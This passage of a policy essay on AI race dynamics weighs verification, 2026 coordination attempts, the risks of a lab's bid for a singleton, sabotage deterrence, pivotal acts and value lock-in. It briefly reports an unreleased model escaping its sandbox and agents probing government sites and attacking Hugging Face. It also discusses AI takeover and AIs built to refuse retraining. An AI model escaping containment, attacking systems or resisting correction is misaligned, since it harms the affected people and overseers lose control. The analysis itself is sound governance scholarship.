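[*T*(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *Pδ*ᵏ]/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*ᵏ(*T* − *P*), or

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *R* at 3 and *P* at 1, these are the lowest values of *δ* at which the agreement holds:

| Reward for cheating (*T*) | Detected after 1 period | Detected after 4 periods |
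|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Suppose each period lasts three months and both developers see a 10% chance each period that the game will end whatever they do. Then *δ* can be at most 0.9. The agreement can survive with the smaller reward even if cheating takes a year to discover, but with the larger reward it fails even if inspectors catch every cheat within three months.

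Verification helps by reducing *k*, since a cheat who is caught sooner enjoys the reward for less time. The calculation assumes no world enforcer, so the only deterrent is the threat that the other side will start racing again. Rivals could also threaten to sabotage a cheat's datacentres, though that has its own dangers.

The result shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two developers who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat. The threat to retaliate also has to be believable. A lab that thinks an open race would kill everyone might let a rival keep cheating rather than join the race.

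A winner-takes-all prize is a more serious problem, because the cheat may win before anyone can punish it. Let *q* be the chance that cheating produces a decisive lead by the time of detection, after which the winner receives *T* for ever. The condition becomes

(1 − *q*)*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

When *T* is 5, the agreement cannot hold if *q* is above 50%, however patient the parties are. When *T* is 50, the limit is about 4%. Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty could work because, in effect, he thought *q* was high.

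The need for a single enforcer depends largely on whether other developers can detect a secret project before its lead becomes decisive. At the speeds METR measured at Anthropic, a few months of cheating would probably not produce a decisive lead, but *q* will rise if AI research keeps accelerating. An agreement should therefore be easier to sustain if developers make it early.

### Two arms-control treaties

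The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 to ban their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. No higher authority could have forced either side to comply, but by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Each side inspected the other's bases and kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

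The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Perhaps longer inspections would have saved it, but by then Russia may have wanted the missiles more than the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme. Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the programme, employed about 30,000 people at its peak, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they got their first detailed account from inside the programme only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

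Neither treaty had an enforcer, but the missile treaty, which had inspections, worked much better than the biological weapons treaty while those inspections lasted. Two cases cannot prove that inspections made the difference, especially since missiles are much easier to count than germs. AI falls between the two in how easily it can be monitored. A large datacentre is hard to hide, but an inspector inside it may not know what the chips are computing, and a better training method can be sent by email.

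### The attempts of 2026

Labs and governments made several attempts to coordinate on AI safety in 2026, or to slow down:

| Attempt | What it involves | Who checks | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | One lab stops its most advanced training | OpenAI | No; OpenAI decides when to resume |
| White House commitment, September | Internal controls and outside audits | Auditors who report to each company's board | No |
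| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Talks, and contact about AI incidents | No inspectors announced | No published obligations |
| Paris call, November | Shared methods for testing models | Independent evaluators, under national authorities | Not by itself |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks | Undecided | No; it is a British proposal for 2027 |

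OpenAI's pauses are the only entries that stopped any training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had halted frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that halt to July. By its own later account, OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

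During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI's pauses count against the claim that no lab can slow down without falling behind. In mid-November OpenAI still had one of the two best released models. But the September pause lasted less than two weeks, and a typical stay at the top of Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. A six-month pause would be a much harder test. The pauses are also weak evidence about agreements between labs, because they did not depend on what OpenAI's rivals did. At a staff meeting, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being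 responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which notes that consensus may be difficult.

Competition law makes consensus harder. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and that Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The suit may fail, but it gives lawyers a reason to keep labs from making the promises that the repeated game requires. In this case a government is part of the obstacle, which it could remove by issuing a waiver or ordering the slowdown itself.

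The White House has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the text states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement.

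*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "They're going to be policing each other." The commitment does not give the companies the means to do so. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audits, and nothing announced so far would let competitors see them. A headline in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a description of the document as "almost like a constitution". Unlike Madison's constitution, which gave each branch the power to resist the others, the document asks each company to watch itself.

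According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. It could become the kind of institution Keohane described if its members had to open their records to one another.

Cooperation between the United States and China is difficult partly because the leader sees little to gain from it. Rugaber and his colleagues report that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but that Trump did not want to cooperate much further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, since America was leading. In the repeated game, his payoff from racing, *P*, would be close to his payoff from cooperating. If *P* is 2.5 instead of 1, with *T* at 5, the lowest *δ* that sustains cooperation rises from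 0.5 to 0.8, even if cheating is detected after one period. Trump also said the race would have no "second place", the belief that makes agreements hardest to keep.

The two presidents met again in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

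Other governments have gone further, though only in a non-binding statement. The Paris call, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), states that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare developers. They include six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China and Google were not among the original signatories, so even a binding version could not yet restrain the whole race.

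The Manchester Compact might reach more of the important countries, because Britain will seek support for it during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed the compact on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). It has no agreed text yet.

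Existing laws do bind individual companies. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Buterin recommends this kind of liability. It may make labs more careful, but it applies only after the damage, and victims could not win compensation if a catastrophe destroyed the courts.

None of these efforts yet gives developers a reliable way to detect cheating by a competitor. A lab could start to change that without a treaty or an antitrust waiver. It could let an outside auditor publish how much computing it uses for training and how capable its unreleased models are, leaving out technical details that would help others catch up. A lab that refuses has a weaker claim that races are unstoppable without a single ruler, because it is withholding some of the information its competitors would need to trust it.

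## What an attempt to take the position would risk

Even if a single authority over AI would make the world safer, trying to create one could make it more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's success would be worth 100 to the world, that its attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, and that failure would do 50 in harm by setting off a war or a more reckless race. The expected value of trying is then 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. Most arguments for a singleton are about the value of success. The chance of success and the harm from failure depend largely on what other people do when they see the attempt coming.

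### Why a side that expects to lose might fight now

War destroys lives and money, so two rational states should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it would expect to win by fighting. Followers of Hobbes often say that states fight because no authority above them stops them from using force, but the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this doesn't explain why they fail to reach such a deal. He gave two main reasons. States hide or exaggerate their strength, so they may disagree about what a fair deal would be. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep to it, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Robert Powell (2006) showed that the commitment problems Fearon described share one basic mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so fast that the side gaining it cannot offer enough today to make up for what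 it will be able to take later.

In a simple example, two states have 100 to share in each of two periods. If they fight, each loses 20 and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is growing stronger, so its rival would have a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10% chance in the second.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the rival. If the rival waits, the rising state can give it at most 100 in the first period. The rising state has no need to offer anything in the second, because fighting then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to the rival. The rival therefore attacks, even though both would prefer a peaceful split of 130 for the rival and 70 for the rising state, which expects only 40 from war. That split would require the rising state to hand over 30 in the second period, when nobody could force it to.

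| Case | Rival's gain from fighting now | Most it can count on in peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 120 | 100 | War |
| Smaller shift (rival still has a 50% chance later) | 120 | 130 | Peace |
| Large shift, but war costs each side 50 | 90 | 100 | Peace |

A forum post on LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. It estimates that a state that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. No other country could then hold that state to its earlier promises. A rival might be happy to share in the wealth from superintelligence, but it would have to rely on that state's goodwill.

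Hidden information makes this worse. Satellites can show how large a datacentre is, but not how good the models inside it are. The post favours more transparency, but adds that a country could become more alarmed when it learns how far behind it is.

### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but people expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. Like the rival in the example, the United States was stronger than it would later be, and several prominent people drew the same conclusion. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless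 it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected the Soviets to give in, but he was willing to fight if they didn't. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the Soviets should leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have their cities razed.

American leaders did not follow this advice, partly because the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. A 1949 military study concluded that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hamper its army's advance into western Europe. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home. Its leaders thought they had more time than they did: in mid-1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Many of them also thought a surprise attack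 would be wrong, and in 1950 President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within months Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the Soviets built one too. Some historians think the Soviet bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. But the world war that the advocates of an ultimatum had feared did not come, although luck may have helped. They had overestimated how bad it would be to live with a nuclear-armed rival, and a war fought on their advice would have killed millions of people to prevent a world war that didn't happen.

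This is encouraging, but the parallel with AI is limited. The Soviet bomb ended America's monopoly without giving the Soviet Union power over America. A superintelligence that could neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons would give the country controlling it that kind of power, so a government falling behind in AI might have more reason to fear the future than Truman did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

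Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states will act on this fear. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival may either lose control of its AI or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect a state that sees such a project to sabotage it. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

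The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on datacentres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Defending against all of these responses would be very hard. They estimate that building datacentres deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

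If they are right, the threat of sabotage would supply the punishment that agreements lack, so several powers could restrain one another without a world enforcer. They call their approach the "Multipolar Strategy", and the same reasoning leads them to object to an American Manhattan Project for AI.

Deterrence through mutual sabotage has several weaknesses. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, and nobody has said exactly how capable a project must become before others may attack it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as a possible default but notes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and sabotage them. A leader's AI might improve its cyberdefences, so the follower could lose the ability to sabotage it just when it needed to. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence over racing,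 but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these risks. They want states to spell out in advance how their responses would escalate, build large datacentres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. They also want states to agree not to fortify their projects, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. That precedent is mixed, because the United States left the treaty in 2002.

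History also does not show that states usually carry out such threats against strong rivals. Neither of the paper's own precedents, Russell's proposal and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme, led to an attack. States have attacked weaker opponents, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025. China and the United States would each have to expect severe retaliation, so the threat may be least credible between the two countries that matter most. The standoff could also be expensive to maintain. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), a set of university lecture notes, includes the costs of peace among the reasons rational states fight, and permanent spying and readiness for attack would be such a cost. MAIM's inventors see it as a way to buy time for verification and do not want it to last for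 decades.

These weaknesses do little to make a bid for control safer. Rivals will wreck the project if deterrence works, and the bid could start a war if deterrence is unstable. The bid avoids both outcomes only if rivals don't notice it or do nothing about it.

### A lab's bid and its own government

A lab has no army or nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its datacentres are on some country's territory. If a foreign government saw an American lab trying to take control, it would probably suspect that the US government was behind the attempt or would soon take over the results, and it might retaliate against the United States. The lab would be exposing millions of people to that risk without asking them or their government.

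The lab and its own government also face a commitment problem. The government could easily seize the company today, but might never be able to once the lab had a decisive lead. The lab could promise to keep obeying the courts, but whether it kept that promise would then depend on its goodwill. A government that took the lab's bid seriously would therefore have good reason to act early.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests, as a partial remedy, building an AI that would refuse to help its owners disempower other countries. A lab could likewise train its models to refuse to help it act against its own government. But outsiders would need to verify the training and know that the lab could not later retrain the models in secret.

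*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which a pseudonymous writer published on LessWrong and in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. This estimate is fairly low mainly because governments are able to intervene. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company.

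The author describes these figures as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges for them. The figures are also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI reliably doing what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would halve the figures, to about 12% and 4%, before adding any risk that AI itself takes over.

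The 8% is also the chance that a company leader succeeds, so it excludes failed attempts. If there were a 40% chance that some company leader would make a bid, an 8% overall chance of success would mean that four bids in five fail, perhaps after provoking a seizure, sabotage or a faster race.

Governments can restrain a company only if they notice what it is doing and want to stop it. Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that her big worry is that society may lose the ability to understand what is happening, because technology changes too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse everyone else. A head of government might also prefer to join forces with the company, which is why nonplus considers that partnership so dangerous.

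### Critch on pivotal acts

A lab that wants only to perform Yudkowsky's pivotal act, the single step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI, would cause some of this trouble before it acted. Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that planning to shut down every other AGI project by force, even non-violent force, harms the institution that makes the plan. Other labs and governments have less reason to trust a company that intends to disable them, so they are less likely to share safety research with it or slow down alongside it, and more likely to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a rise in enmity, which makes every team take more risks.

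In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes changing course through many acts by many people and institutions instead. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risk-taking. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. One commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that anything strong enough to work would be something respectable institutions won't consider.

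*Pivotal acts means something specific*, another defence of pivotal acts, replies to critics who say that heroism never makes a big difference or that no pivotal act has happened before. It argues that such general rules cannot show whether AGI is the exception. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Critch's objection about how rivals would react to this particular plan.

A more direct reply is that a lab with a fast enough lead could complete the act before anyone responded, which would make the reaction harmless. The lab would first have to get through the period before its lead is decisive, when its competitors are only months behind, as Cotra notes they are now. If rivals or governments had a 5% chance each month of discovering the plan and acting on it, the chance of their doing so within 18 months would be 60%. If faster AI research cut the period to six months, the chance would still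 be 26%.

The lab would also have to judge its lead correctly without seeing its rivals' best models, and its AI would have to perform the act safely the first time. Everyone who knew the plan would have to keep it secret. People familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal debates have already talked to Axios, so a lab could hardly count on years of silence about a plan to shut down everyone else. If the plan did stay secret, no outsider could tell the lab that it was a mistake.

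## Whether a bad outcome could be undone

If a bid for control succeeds and the new ruler turns out badly, the harm to the world depends on whether anyone can later put things right. Bostrom counts a bad singleton among the major risks of creating one, because "all the eggs are in one basket."

Bostrom points out that when a single state goes bad, other states limit the damage. Competitors may overtake it, invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may emigrate. New technology and scientific ideas arrive from abroad, and better-run societies give its citizens a model for reform or revolution. East Germany lost so many people to the West that it built a wall in 1961, and the state lasted less than a year after the wall opened in 1989. These corrections can fail, as North Korea's long survival beside a much richer neighbour shows.

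People living under a bad singleton could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* puts it, because they would have nowhere else to go.

### How tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He also published extracts on Econlib (2005). Military defeat ended Hitler's regime after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

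Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can manage succession, and that foreign rivals make this difficult. To keep up with them, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals. Caplan therefore sees great danger in technology that helps manage succession and in movement towards world government.

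*When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, found that the system a dictator built usually survives the dictator's death. According to their summary for Good Authority, coups occurred in 6% of cases in the year a leader died in office, compared with 32% when a leader left in another way. Caplan's examples are consistent with this. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin's death, and China's Communist Party still rules after Mao's. Both men's successors were less brutal, but they did not give up power.

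Coups and revolts have removed many other autocrats. Coups accounted for as much as half of all removals in the 1960s and 1970s, but their share later fell below 10%, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. The share removed by revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. Rulers' mistakes have mattered even more in bringing about democracy. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every democratisation since 1800 and finds that in more than two-thirds, the rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered. Deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third.

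Advanced AI could make all of these ways out less likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to train an AGI to imitate him closely, and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Such a regime would have no succession problem and no disloyal generals. If it ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign army to fear either. Superintelligent advisers would also make a ruler much less likely to lose power by mistake. Judging by past democratisations, losing that way out could matter most.

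A regime might not need to watch its population or suppress revolts if that population were designed to support it. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. Caplan's focus on totalitarian regimes may therefore be too narrow, because a permanent dictatorship could survive without most of the surveillance and terror associated with totalitarianism.

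In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate also counts regimes that eventually end, so the two views are probably closer than they look.

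### How a regime could preserve its values

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a set of values could outlast everyone who chose it. It defines a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. This definition covers cases where rulers could change course but never do, which a stricter definition would exclude.

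The argument has two main premises. One is that computers can preserve a detailed set of values exactly, which human memory and written laws cannot do. The other is that AGI could enforce those values against anyone who wanted to change them. As Forethought summarises it, a dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
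2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for example by building every police and military AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that its successors still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US constitution means.

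A ruler would not need all of this on the first day. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. For example, if the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of surviving the first seven, or 1,270 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If it instead halves the risk each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, its chance of surviving never drops below about 81%.

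### Drift and decay

Robin Hanson doubts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. People's values also change during their lives, and software changes and decays even though it never has to die. Hanson is also sceptical that one AI will leap far enough ahead to take over. Even if one power dominated the Earth, he expects it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

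Reloading the original AGI would partly solve the problem of drift. It would work best for simple rules, such as a ban on building rival armies. With more complex values, the original would have to judge disputes about things that did not exist when its makers trained it, and two faithful copies might disagree. Drift also might not help people living under a tyrant, because an AI that stopped serving the tyrant might start to pursue goals of its own that were no better for them.

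Large institutions may also decay. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson compares world government to software whose parts become so entangled that every change is harder than the last. He cites a 2023 paper by Scheffer and colleagues that found ancient states decaying with age. His evidence on firms is more mixed, since older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die. In most of these cases, something else could replace what decayed. Hanson counts decay among the dangers of world government because a decaying one would have no replacement, so it could last a long time in poor condition and then bring down civilisation with it.

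He has since found a more worrying possibility in futarchy, a system he favours in which people would choose measurable goals and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to achieve them. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* warns that a futarchy with the goal of preserving itself might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. So the hope that a bad world government would collapse depends partly on its being badly run, and a government with superintelligent help might be run well.

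### Lock-in without a single ruler

A world with many powers can also reach an outcome it cannot undo. The clearest case is extinction, which an AI race could cause. Forethought describes several others. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to enforce it permanently. A single country could make its own constitution permanent, whatever the rest of the world did.

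If defence became and remained much easier than attack, conquest would stop and each power could keep what it had. Star systems might be especially easy to defend, so whoever reached them first could own them indefinitely. This complicates Buterin's plan to favour defensive technology, because defences that protect a free country from a tyrant would also protect a tyrant from two of the corrections Bostrom lists, being overtaken and being invaded.

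Still, a world of frozen borders would probably contain some good societies as well as bad ones. People in the bad ones might learn from the good ones or escape to them, if their rulers allowed it. A bad singleton could ruin every society at once, so the same degree of permanence does more harm under one ruler than under many.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a world with many actors has a 20% chance of permanent catastrophe. A single actor would cut this to 5% by ending the race, but if it avoids catastrophe, there is a chance *q* that it is a bad holder of power. A good future is worth 1, and a catastrophe or a bad holder is worth 0.

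Many actors are then worth 0.80, and one actor is worth 0.95(1 − *q*). The two are equal when

0.95(1 − *q*) = 0.80, so *q* = 1 − 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.16.

The single actor is the better choice only if the chance of a bad holder is below about 16%.

Bad rule might not destroy everything. Let *r* be the chance that it ends and the world recovers fully, and let *v* be the value of a world in which it never ends. A bad holder is then worth *b* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*v*, and the threshold rises to 0.158/(1 − *b*). The table shows how this and other changes affect the result, starting from the basic case each time:

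| Change to the basic case | One actor is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Half of bad holders lose power and the world recovers | 32% |
| Bad rule is permanent but worth a quarter of a good future | 21% |
| Both of these | 42% |
| Permanent bad rule is as bad as a good future is good | 8% |
| Many actors carry a 10% risk of catastrophe | 5% |
| One actor carries a 15% risk of catastrophe | 6% |
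| Many actors that avoid catastrophe have a 10% chance of locking in something worthless | 24% |
| Other civilisations make up three-quarters of the loss from a catastrophe | 4% |

The last row follows a suggestion in MacAskill's essay. He thinks that if humans went extinct and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation, and that if none did, aliens might settle this part of the universe. If their civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than people assume. That would greatly weaken the case for accepting a ruler to prevent extinction. But the argument applies only to extinction, because after an AI takeover the AI would probably still be there and leave no room for another civilisation.

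Small disagreements about the danger of a race therefore greatly change how sure someone must be that a single ruler would be good. Someone who thinks the risk with many actors is 20% can accept a moderately trustworthy ruler, but someone who thinks it is 10% needs to be about 95% sure that the ruler would be good.

Recovery matters nearly as much, but it takes more than the end of a bad regime. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, calls a dystopia a "dark age" if it leaves humanity's prospects intact when it ends. A regime that fell after a thousand years and left people more likely to collapse than to recover would still be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Only a dark age counts towards *r*, and even counting that is generous, because it ignores the suffering of everyone who lived through it.

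Caplan's 5% allows for the chance that no world government ever forms, so it is not an estimate of *q*. If that government had a one-in-three chance of forming, his figure would imply about a 15% chance that, once formed, it would become totalitarian and last a thousand years. This would be just inside the basic threshold, before counting other ways a ruler could be bad. Caplan concluded, more cautiously, that unification could be a greater threat than the dangers it was supposed to prevent. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, but isn't sure how to make the trade-off.

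### Whether an interim holder could bind itself

An expiry date is meant to raise *r*. If *q* is 30%, for example, the single actor in the basic case is better only if the holder leaves and the world recovers in at least 47% of cases with a bad holder. The date adds protection only if it works against a holder that no longer wants to leave.

Nobody could force a true singleton to keep a promise to give up power on a set date, so enforcing the date would take one of two designs. Either outsiders would keep enough power to remove the controlling actor, which would then not be a true singleton, or an AI that the actor could not retrain would enforce the date.

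Outsiders might keep control of something the holder needs, such as new chips or the keys to its datacentres. The holder's authority should lapse unless they renew it, so it has to persuade them if it wants more time. Buterin's weekly signatures for AI chips would work this way. But the holder may not stay dependent on them. With superintelligent help, it could build its own chip factories or break the locks. Its term therefore has to be shorter than the time it needs to become independent, and nobody knows how long that is. The five years that MacAskill's treaty allows after AGI could easily be too long if AI research is moving very fast.

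The other design uses the methods of lock-in to limit the ruler. The ruler's police and military AIs would enforce a constitution with an end date, and would refuse any order to extend it or to change their training. Forethought thinks that countries could in principle verify one another's AIs in a similar way, if they learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. But an AI that can refuse such orders from everyone has the final say until the end date, so nobody could correct the end-date clause if it were badly written.

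MacAskill calls the general problem the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop others from making everything permanent. He has proposed a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a period might cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Hanson's worry is most serious if the central power decides when people have reflected enough.

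An interim holder also needs a rule for whether its term can be extended in an emergency. A fixed end date could restart the race at a dangerous moment, but a holder allowed to extend its own term would have a strong incentive to declare emergencies. Letting only outsiders grant extensions is safer, provided they can inspect what the holder is doing. The institution due to take over must also be ready in time. If it isn't, even well-meaning people may think it reckless to end the holder's term, and each extension would give the holder more time to entrench itself.

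As another safeguard, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton deliberately maintain different societies within itself. People could then move between them and copy what worked, which would restore some of the corrections lost under a single ruler. This would also preserve communities that have experience governing themselves and could take over later. But the ruler would still face no threat of being invaded or overtaken, and could abolish the differences if it turned bad.

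These designs are most credible if the holder accepts them while others can still refuse to cooperate. Before gaining a decisive lead, a lab that wanted to hold power only temporarily would have to give outsiders the keys, the right to inspect its models, and control over any extension of its power.

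## Whether the holder would abuse the position

Time limits on the position and keys held by outsiders matter most if the holder starts with good intentions but later loses them, as OpenAI's founders feared one of their own might. Political scientists have asked how much circumstances shape a ruler's behaviour, regardless of the ruler's character.

### Whose support a ruler needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want above all to stay in power, so they look after the people who can remove them. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs, perhaps millions of voters in a democracy or a few generals in a military dictatorship.

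A ruler can reward supporters with private favours, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as roads and fair courts, which benefit everyone. The more supporters a ruler needs, the smaller each one's share of the private favours. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 to spend, needs *W* supporters and spends *g* on public goods, which give each supporter a benefit worth 2√*g*. Each supporter also gets (10,000 − *g*)/*W* in private payments. A supporter's total benefit is highest when *g* = *W*². To maximise it, a ruler who needs 100 supporters spends everything on public goods, one who needs 50 spends a quarter, and one who needs 10 spends 1%.

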